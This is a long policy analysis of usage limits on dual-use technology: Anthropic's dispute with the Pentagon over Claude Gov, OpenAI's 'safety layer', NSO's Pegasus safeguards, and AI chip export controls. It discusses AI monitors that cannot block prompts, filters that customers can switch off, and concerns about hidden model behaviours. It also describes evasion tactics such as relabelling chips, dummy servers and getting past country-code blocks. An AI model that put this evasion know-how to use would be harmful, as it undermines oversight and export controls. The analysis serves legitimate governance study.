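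Neither side depended entirely on the other. Microsoft estimated in 2023 that the partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, a small amount for a company of its size. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites a Globes report that defence units have moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, and that the ministry wants to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026.

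### A limit that existed only in the contract

Anthropic could see less of the Pentagon's use of Claude than Microsoft could see of Unit 8200's storage. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. That July the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

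The department's terms were looser than Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

The court describes this as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov included a monitor that recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the monitor could not block anything. Once a model was running on the department's systems, Anthropic could not change it or switch it off.

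The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a civilian public health agency, had the opposite experience in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

| Customer and service | What the provider could see | What the provider could stop |
|---|---|---|
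| Unit 8200 on Azure | Business records such as storage use, but not the files | Any subscription, though the customer could move its data first |
| CDC on commercial Claude | Activity that Anthropic's real-time safeguards detected | Individual requests, including legitimate ones |
| Defense Department on Claude Gov | Neither the prompts nor their risk scores | Nothing once the model was running, though it could refuse to supply the next model |

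The technical limits therefore obstructed a public health agency that had apparently done nothing wrong, but no technical limit would have stopped the military from breaking its contract. The court's account contains no evidence that the military broke it.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and to let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

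The department argued that Anthropic was giving itself an "operational veto" by restricting lawful operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. If so, a commander could reasonably object to waiting for a supplier's answer while defending a base against incoming drones. Unlike a software company, the government is also accountable to voters, Congress and the courts for how it fights.

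Thayer (2026) defends the department on behalf of the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the military faces too much uncertainty when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he said that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". If an agency lawfully holds travel, phone and financial records, an analyst might need a week to combine them into a profile of one person, and this slowness protects most people. An agent could profile millions of people without breaking any law. Amodei also said that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations, and he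 repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Anthropic's case seems stronger on weapons than on surveillance. A developer that has tested its model may well know better than the buyer where it fails, and a manufacturer can sensibly refuse to sell a product for a use it isn't safe for. The surveillance limit depends less on technical knowledge, because it concerns what the law should forbid. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that Congress should settle such questions. That would be better than leaving them to contract negotiations, but until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles to such surveillance.

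### From a deadline to a government-wide ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

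Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

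The contract gave the department little power over Anthropic, because the company could survive losing up to $200 million over two years. The threat to its other business was much more serious. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. Anthropic was suing the government, so it had reason to estimate high. Its revenue grew that spring, but by then a judge had suspended the measures. A smaller provider might have given in before a judge could intervene.

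Anthropic had some bargaining power too, because the government still wanted its models. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Microsoft could switch off a service that a military was using, but Anthropic had no such switch, and the government stopped defending the memo's claim in court. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral judgements into a model before delivering it. The department's worry now extended beyond the written restrictions to the possibility that Anthropic would hide them in the model itself.

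The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that these tests were inadequate. No test can rule out every hidden behaviour in a model, whoever supplies it. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

### Two laws and two courts

The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the designation did not meet the legal definition, which concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Anthropic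 had openly insisted on contract terms, which is very different from covert sabotage. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

Lin did not order the department to accept Anthropic's terms or to keep using Claude. Outlook Business's *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that the department kept removing Anthropic's products and planned to finish by 30 September.

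The other case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict.

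On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors for Pentagon work.

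The judges had disagreed openly at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Rao's remark is as true of the models the department would buy instead as it is of Claude. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the industry association CCIA, argues that the ruling makes more kinds of conduct count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

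On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The full court appears not to have decided by then, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

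Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. A provider can still refuse to sell for a particular use, and the department can buy from someone else. The courts disagree about how far the government may go in punishing a provider that refuses.

### OpenAI's deal and the "safety layer"

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. Hegseth's January order covered every contract for AI services, so OpenAI presumably had to accept the clause on lawful use.

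The deal between OpenAI and the department reportedly also included a technical safeguard. In an internal memo that leaked to the press, Amodei referred to it as a "safety layer" and dismissed it as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since his company had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

The court's account of the dispute does not describe the layer, whose value would depend on where the model runs and who controls the safeguards. If the model ran on OpenAI's servers and only OpenAI could change the filters, OpenAI could block forbidden requests even if the department objected. If the department ran its own copy on a classified network and could switch the filters off, OpenAI would be relying on the contract, much as Anthropic did with Claude Gov.

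Even a filter under OpenAI's control would probably work better for weapons than for surveillance, since matching phone records looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American citizens. If the filter blocked something the department's lawyers considered legal, the department could also argue that OpenAI had broken the contract's clause on lawful use.

Anthropic had strict wording but no technical means of enforcing it, while OpenAI may have accepted looser wording with some technical protection. A filter that OpenAI controlled would probably prevent more misuse than Anthropic's two prohibitions could. If the department controlled the filter, it would prevent less than it seemed to, and without the two prohibitions, the uses they cover would not breach the contract.

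### Terms tailored to one government

An army that followed Anthropic's general bans on weapons software, battlefield management and tracking people could use Claude for little beyond office work and research. The current usage policy therefore lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities. Anthropic can do so only if it judges that the contract's restrictions and applicable safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms.

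This makes sense because government agencies do very different jobs. A tax authority might need to analyse people's finances, and a foreign intelligence agency might need to track suspects abroad, but neither needs permission to do what the other does. In both cases, the law limits what the customer can do, and Anthropic decides which lawful uses it will support. The Pentagon's clause would take that decision away from Anthropic.

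The policy lists no restriction that Anthropic must keep in every government contract. Neither of the two limits Anthropic defended against the Pentagon appears in the clause. The company could therefore give them up in a future contract without changing its public policy, and outsiders might never find out. Its conduct in February is better evidence than the clause that it will keep them, although later managers under similar pressure might decide differently.

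It is also unclear how Anthropic could know whether its safeguards are adequate when it can't see what the customer does. Claude Gov already records risk scores, so a contract could let an official outside the military chain of command, such as an inspector general, review them and investigate the highest-scoring prompts. The department would not have to call Anthropic during an operation, and someone other than the people using Claude could check whether they were keeping to the contract.

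## Pegasus spyware: an export licence, a use contract and a blocked country code

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells spyware to governments. Its best-known product, Pegasus, infects a phone and copies data from it, sometimes without the owner tapping on anything. A log already records which phones each operator targets, and it is the kind of record that an inspector general could review at the Pentagon. Customers can't alter the log, but NSO can open it only with the customer's permission.

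Pegasus is a useful comparison, although it is not an AI agent and has only one function. NSO and the Israeli government restricted it with almost every kind of gate discussed so far, and journalists, researchers and courts have spent ten years finding out what its customers did with it.

### The licence, the vetting and the contract

Israel treats Pegasus as a defence product. NSO needs a marketing licence from the Ministry of Defense before it can discuss a sale and an export licence before it can complete one. NSO's chief executive at the time told a US court that each buyer must also sign an end-use undertaking, which covers who will use Pegasus and commits the buyer to using it only to prevent and investigate terrorism and crime (Hulio, 2020, *Declaration of Shalev Hulio in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*). The ministry can ask for documents about the buyer's intentions, and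 can refuse or revoke the licence.

NSO Group also vets buyers itself. Its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) describes a score from 1 to 100 for each country, based on published indices of human rights, the rule of law and corruption. NSO does not sell to countries that score below 25, and it keeps a list of 58 countries it will not do business with. From 2021 to 2023 it rejected about 10% of potential new sales over human rights concerns. Its 56 customers, in 31 countries, were mostly police forces and intelligence agencies.

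The contract limits Pegasus to terrorism and serious crime, and forbids customers from targeting people for their political opinions or for lawfully defending human rights. An independent authority must approve surveillance in writing. According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), the contract's definitions of these crimes override domestic law where the two materially conflict. On paper, a government therefore can't get round the limit by passing a law that calls its critics terrorists.

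NSO enforces part of this with technical settings. It configures Pegasus for each customer to match the contract and the export licence, for example by limiting the number of phones or the countries covered, and the customer cannot change the configuration. Hulio said customers also could not use Pegasus against US mobile numbers or any device inside the United States. NSO also has a kill switch that remotely shuts down a customer's whole system and disconnects it from the phones it has infected.

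### Confirmed targets and a list of 50,000 numbers

Reports of misuse began in 2016, when Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, described the United Arab Emirates' use of Pegasus against the human rights defender Ahmed Mansoor. A year later, a *New York Times* investigation found that Mexico's government had used Pegasus against human rights lawyers, journalists and anti-corruption activists. *United States Makes Efforts to Curb Misuse of Surveillance Technology* recounts both cases and the 2021 Pegasus Project, in which 17 media organisations investigated a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers.

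The available figures count very different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50,000 | Phone numbers that customers may have targeted | The list the Pegasus Project uncovered |
| Dozens | Phones confirmed as hacked | The Pegasus Project's investigation |
| About 1,400 | Devices targeted through WhatsApp in 2019 | WhatsApp's lawsuit |
| "Between hundreds and tens of thousands" | All target devices | Testimony by NSO's head of research, quoted by ThePrint |

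A number on the list does not prove that anyone attacked the phone. Attacks may still have been common despite the small count of confirmed hacks, because investigators can confirm a hack only by examining the phone, and most owners have no reason to hand theirs over. The 2021 NSO report claims that allegations of misuse amounted to less than 0.5% of the times customers had used Pegasus over three years. That figure may also miss misuse, because people can't complain about spyware they never noticed.

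Buyers in democracies broke the rules too. Lawfare notes that Israel's Ministry of Justice and its State Comptroller both found that Israeli police had used Pegasus in ways that violated criminal procedure, and that a European Parliament inquiry found abuses in some member states. The misuse continued after NSO tightened its procedures. In February 2025, according to The Record, Amnesty International found that Pegasus had been used against two Serbian journalists, its third such finding in Serbia in two years.

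In the Emirati, Mexican and Israeli cases, the customers were genuine government bodies that repurposed the spyware.

### Diplomats with foreign phone numbers

In December 2021, Suderman, Tucker and Bajak (2021) reported in *NSO Group spyware used to hack State Department employees* that someone had used Pegasus to hack the iPhones of 11 US State Department employees in Uganda, some of whom appear to have been local Ugandan staff. Bing and Menn (2021) had already counted at least nine employees, based in Uganda or working on matters related to it, in *U.S. State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware*. Both teams of reporters relied on anonymous sources, and neither could identify the attacker.

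The block on US numbers did not protect these employees because their phones had foreign numbers, without the US country code, +1, according to Dawn's *US State Department phones hacked with Israeli company spyware*, a version of the Reuters story. The second limit did not help either, because the phones were in Africa.

The block may still have worked exactly as NSO designed it. According to *Why Pegasus Scandal Is A Wake-Up Call For US* (Sharma, 2021), apparently none of the 50,000 numbers on the Pegasus Project's list began with +1.

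| Phone | US number? | In the United States? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American diplomat in Uganda with her US phone | Yes | No | Blocked |
| The same diplomat with a Ugandan phone | No | No | Not blocked |
| French journalist visiting New York | No | Yes | Blocked until he leaves |
| Suspected bomber in Uganda with a US phone | Yes | No | Blocked, though the contract would allow it |
| Ugandan journalist in Uganda | No | No | Not blocked, though the contract forbids it |

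A phone number's country code shows which country's numbering system it belongs to, but not the owner's nationality, employer or criminal record. The US government wanted to protect its personnel from foreign spying, and the software used the country code as a proxy for whether the owner needed that protection. This works well for Americans at home but badly for diplomats, who have good reason to get a local number when they move abroad and are among the Americans foreign intelligence services most want to listen to.

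The number block does nothing to enforce the contract's main limit, because a Mexican journalist and a Mexican drug trafficker both have Mexican numbers. Only the reason for the surveillance makes the trafficker a permitted target.

NSO has since added more specific checks. Pegasus now compares each target device with a blocklist and uninstalls itself if it finds a match. A check on email addresses is meant to protect certain officials and military personnel. A blocklist could protect a diplomat with a Ugandan phone, but only if someone supplies the phone's identifier, and the State Department might reasonably hesitate to give NSO a list of its diplomats' phones. Nobody could compile a complete list of the world's journalists and activists. In 2021, NSO said it had not yet determined whether any technology could stop customers from targeting vulnerable groups.

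Another addition, the "operator statement", comes closer to testing the purpose. Before each installation, the operator must enter the legal basis, the authorisation for the target and the name of the approving authority. NSO also offers a system for managing warrants, similar to the requirement that the consultant in Mali had removed from his surveillance platform. These steps might stop an officer who has forgotten to get a warrant. An officer who wants to spy on a journalist can enter a false reason, although that entry would be useful evidence in a later investigation.

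### How NSO learned of misuse

NSO mostly learned about misuse from outsiders. Of the 12 reports it examined in 2020, 11 came from external whistleblowers, the media or campaign groups. Five of the 12 led to full investigations, and by the time NSO published its 2021 report, one of these had ended with it cutting off the customer. NSO said the other seven either gave it too little information to investigate or clearly had nothing to do with its system.

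| Period | Investigations NSO reported | Customers it says it cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to mid-2021 | 12 investigations and preliminary reviews in 2020; no total for the other years | 5 |
| 2021 to 2023 | 19 | 6 suspended or terminated |
| 2024 | 3 | 1 |
| Report of January 2026 | No figure | No figure |

The last two rows come from Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims*. The first two periods overlap, so some customers may appear in both. NSO does not name the customers, and outsiders cannot check the counts.

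Even so, NSO's own figures show that vetting a government was a poor guarantee of how it would behave. Six customers is about a tenth of the 56 to 60 NSO had in those years, and all six had passed a state licence review. Vetting may still have kept out worse buyers. NSO credits its compliance work for a fall in reports of misuse by 2023, but attackers may also have become harder to detect.

In the Uganda case, Apple had warned people whose iPhones it believed someone had hacked with Pegasus, including the State Department employees. Suderman and colleagues quote NSO as saying that, once asked about the phones, it "immediately shut down all the customers potentially relevant to this case". The kill switch evidently worked quickly, but NSO again used it only after outsiders had found the victims.

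NSO says it could not have known sooner because it does not operate Pegasus and cannot see whom its customers target. Some security researchers dispute this. They told Suderman and colleagues that government clients could not run the online infrastructure themselves, and said they had confirmed centralised control of operations after a phone was infected. This casts doubt on NSO's claim that it only helps customers set up the system, though it would not prove that NSO knew who the targets were.

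The export licences may have made oversight harder. Hulio told the court that they forbid NSO's employees to operate Pegasus for customers and allow remote access only for maintenance. This rule sensibly keeps a private company out of secret investigations, but it also prevents the people responsible for enforcing the contract from routinely checking whom customers target.

### The US blacklist and the WhatsApp lawsuit

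In November 2021, a month before the Uganda reports, the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which barred the company from using US technology. A former Commerce official told Suderman and colleagues that NSO was the first company outside China to be listed over human rights violations. Many firms avoid companies on the list altogether, and the credit agency Moody's warned that NSO might default on more than $300 million in loans.

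The blacklist punished NSO for what its customers had done. This gives a seller a strong reason to choose customers carefully, especially when they are states it could hardly take to court. NSO survived, however, and was still blacklisted in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026).

WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, had sued NSO in October 2019 over the attack on about 1,400 devices, which exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls. NSO argued that it shared the immunity of the governments it worked for. An appeals court rejected this argument, which the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press notes could have given spyware firms almost complete protection in US courts.

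*WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Judge Phyllis Hamilton found in December 2024 that NSO had broken two computer-misuse laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025, but Hamilton cut that to about $4 million in October. The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO says that cutting off six customers cost it $57 million in revenue, an average of about $9.5 million each, which is more than twice the judgment.

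Hamilton's permanent injunction could cost NSO much more. It forbids NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts or selling technology that interacts with WhatsApp without permission. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. NSO has appealed against the injunction, the damages and the finding of liability.

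In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. Its evidence was a statement by one Meta investigator, who linked 23 new accounts to NSO by their registration patterns, devices and connections to known NSO infrastructure. WhatsApp withheld the details because spyware companies could use them to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton refused. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, quotes her as saying that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail. She found that WhatsApp had not proved a violation by "clear and convincing evidence", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

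An AI provider that sues a customer could face the same choice between winning the case and keeping its detection methods secret. It can usually avoid this choice by closing the account instead.

Victims have had less success in court than WhatsApp. On 30 September 2026 the same federal district court dismissed a lawsuit by journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation whose staff were targets of Pegasus. The Knight Institute, which represents the journalists, says in *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* that they intend to appeal.

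### Fifty-six customers and one function

NSO should have found it easier to police its customers' purposes than an AI company does. It had fewer than a hundred customers, and its staff could visit them. Each use of Pegasus had a specific target, so whether a use complied with the contract depended mainly on whether that person was a legitimate suspect. A company that sells a general-purpose agent may have millions of users and cannot list in advance everything they will ask for.

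NSO's customers were states, which keep their investigations secret and decide for themselves whom to suspect. NSO acknowledges that there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can demand of a government. An insurer that ranks job applicants with an AI agent has less power to resist such demands, because a regulator can inspect it and the provider can stop serving it without upsetting a government.

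Most AI providers can also see more of what their customers do than NSO says it can. A reviewer could notice, for example, that a customer is compiling a dossier on a well-known journalist. The Pegasus record is therefore weak evidence about providers that can read their customers' requests, but much stronger evidence about arrangements such as Claude Gov, in which the provider has given up that ability.

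Account settings have the same problem as the country code, even if the provider sees everything, because they also check a stand-in for the prohibited use. Suppose a provider tried to prevent the ranking of job applicants by switching off document comparison for every account registered to a recruitment firm. A recruitment firm could then no longer compare two office leases, but the insurer's personnel manager could still ask for the best 20 of 300 applicants, because her account belongs to an insurance company.

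## Export controls on AI chips and models

A seller can learn little about what a buyer will do with a product from a phone's country code or the buyer's registered line of business. Governments have long had this problem with dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A hospital and a weapons laboratory may want the same computer chip for much the same kind of calculation. Under export control, the buyer promises to keep to the permitted use, and the state can inspect the buyer and imprison people who break the rules, powers that a company enforcing a usage policy does not have.

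### From a listed product to an inspection

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology. An exporter checks the product and destination to see whether the sale needs a licence. Advanced AI chips are on the list because of their computing performance.

Suppose a company in Malaysia that says it runs a data centre orders 2,000 such chips from a distributor in California. If the sale needs a licence, the distributor applies to BIS and describes the product, the buyer and the purpose. The buyer may have to sign an end-use undertaking much like the one for Pegasus, stating what it will do with the chips and promising not to pass them on without permission.

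The distributor must also get a satisfactory explanation for any warning sign it notices before it ships, whether or not the sale needs a licence. BIS publishes examples of these signs, such as a buyer whose business doesn't fit the product, who turns down installation and training, or who gives a freight company's address as the final destination.

After delivery, an American official may visit the data centre, count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the paperwork. The rules still apply after the first sale. If the Malaysian company resells the chips to a firm in China, it needs a US licence for that sale too, even though no American company takes part.

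### The catch-all rule and what the seller knows

No list can include everything that might be useful to a weapons programme, so catch-all rules cover unlisted goods when the seller knows they are for a forbidden use, such as making missiles or chemical weapons. An ordinary industrial pump can be exported to most countries without a licence until the seller learns that the buyer wants it for a nerve gas plant. This is a context-defined use, like ranking job applicants, because the danger comes from what the buyer plans to do with the pump.

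US regulations define knowledge broadly. A seller counts as knowing about a prohibited use if it is aware of a high probability of that use or deliberately ignores the signs. But a seller who asks the usual questions and is told plausible lies does not count as knowing, so the catch-all rule does not apply to the sale. The buyer who lied may be in a country that will not extradite anyone. If a similar rule covered AI agents, the provider in the recruitment example would not have broken it, because the firm told the provider that the agent would schedule interviews.

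BIS can partly solve this problem by notifying companies directly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the "is informed" letter, in which BIS confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, so the company can't later plead ignorance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, usually to restrict sales to specific buyers.

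### How many chips reached China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000 (CNAS, 2025). One of its sources was sellers' advertisements. Listings for servers offered about 1,200 controlled chips on average and listings for separate cards about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. CNAS considered these data patchy and probably unreliable. A seller can advertise chips it doesn't have, and two sellers can advertise the same ones.

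Epoch AI, a research group, has a newer figure based partly on allegations of diversion (passing a controlled product to a forbidden user or use). By the end of 2025, chips with the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s had allegedly been diverted or gone missing. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or produced itself, so smuggling would account for about a fifth of the country's total if all the allegations were true and all the chips were in China. Courts have not yet confirmed most of the allegations, and Epoch AI treats its figure as neither an upper nor a lower limit.

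These estimates can't show a trend, because CNAS modelled one year's smuggling and Epoch AI added up allegations over several years. Both suggest that diversion is a substantial business. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because smugglers combine several tactics that investigators tend to look at separately.

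### A false brand name and dummy servers

In December 2025 the US Justice Department made public a smuggling case it called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips and falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who in China would receive them.

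Prosecutors alleged that two other men worked with a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company in a related scheme. Buyers told suppliers that the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers at American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with those of "Sandkyan", apparently an invented company, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

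The false declaration worked because a sale to an American customer is not an export, so the supplier had no reason to apply for a licence and BIS had nothing to review. Physical and financial evidence exposed the group. Investigators traced more than $50 million in payments to Hsu and Hao Global back to China, and authorities seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

In a second case, in March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the indictment, the group set up thousands of dummy servers for inspections after the real ones had gone to China. If the charges are true, an inspector who counted boxes and read labels would have confirmed a false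 declaration.

Switching on the machines might have exposed the trick, but few officials are available to do this. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and one of them covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bureau has asked Congress to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, which would pay for more visits. The bureau also has to keep its blacklist up to date, but as of July 2026 it had not added an entity since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

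CSIS would have the companies that handle the chips do more of the work. It proposes that the government certify distributors and require them to use approved logistics firms, which would report to BIS. Digital shipping documents would make it harder to mislabel an AI server as a generic computer part.

### Chips that report where they are

A technical check could replace some of the visits. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. The signals, or "pings", are the strictest option.

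A ping can show the maximum distance between a chip and a server because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends the chip a question and gets a signed answer within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer, which makes the chip seem further away, but can't speed it up. To get around this, the smuggler would have to extract the secret key the chip uses to sign its answers, or disable the check.

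A ping is a better test than counting servers because a dummy server can't sign a reply. It also doesn't rely on the buyer's word.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster wants the bill to pass, and he said Nvidia never put this in writing. The company did not comment. Even so, it is hard to take a technical objection at face value when the leading manufacturer doesn't make it in technical discussions.

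A location verification requirement was close to becoming law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act is apparently one of them. Another would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. One of the sponsors was still urging the Senate to pass the legislation in remarks his office released on 6 December (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026).

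### Renting chips without moving them

Even if the Malaysian data centre is real and every ping confirms that all 2,000 chips are in it, the company could rent them over the internet to an AI developer in China, which could train its model on them and download it. This would involve no smuggling, and the chips would stay where the buyer promised to keep them.

US export rules have traditionally not covered remote access to cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which providing this access is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have widely relied on these opinions. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill was still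 pending at the end of June.

Such a law would close an obvious gap, but it would also make controlling chips much more like controlling an AI agent, because a cloud company would have to find out who its customer is and what the customer is computing. A Chinese developer could rent chips through a shell company in Singapore, much as MiniMax used one to resell Claude. The cloud company may see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which would help it recognise the training of a large model, but it would learn much less about what the model is for.

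### The order of 12 June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department treated remote access to them as an export. On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter's central requirement was that Anthropic obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg).

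For this purpose, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered a Canadian programmer in Toronto, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees in San Francisco. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

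Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, rather than for only some customers. The immediate reason was that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The details customers give at sign-up don't establish citizenship. Even a foreign passport would not have shown that the order applied to a customer, because the holder might be a permanent resident, whom the order did not cover.

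It is less clear why the government didn't begin with particular customers. Lutnick cited two legal powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, describes fear of such diversion as the reason for the order. But the letter contained no evidence of that risk, and restricting every foreigner goes far beyond military intelligence users in a few countries.

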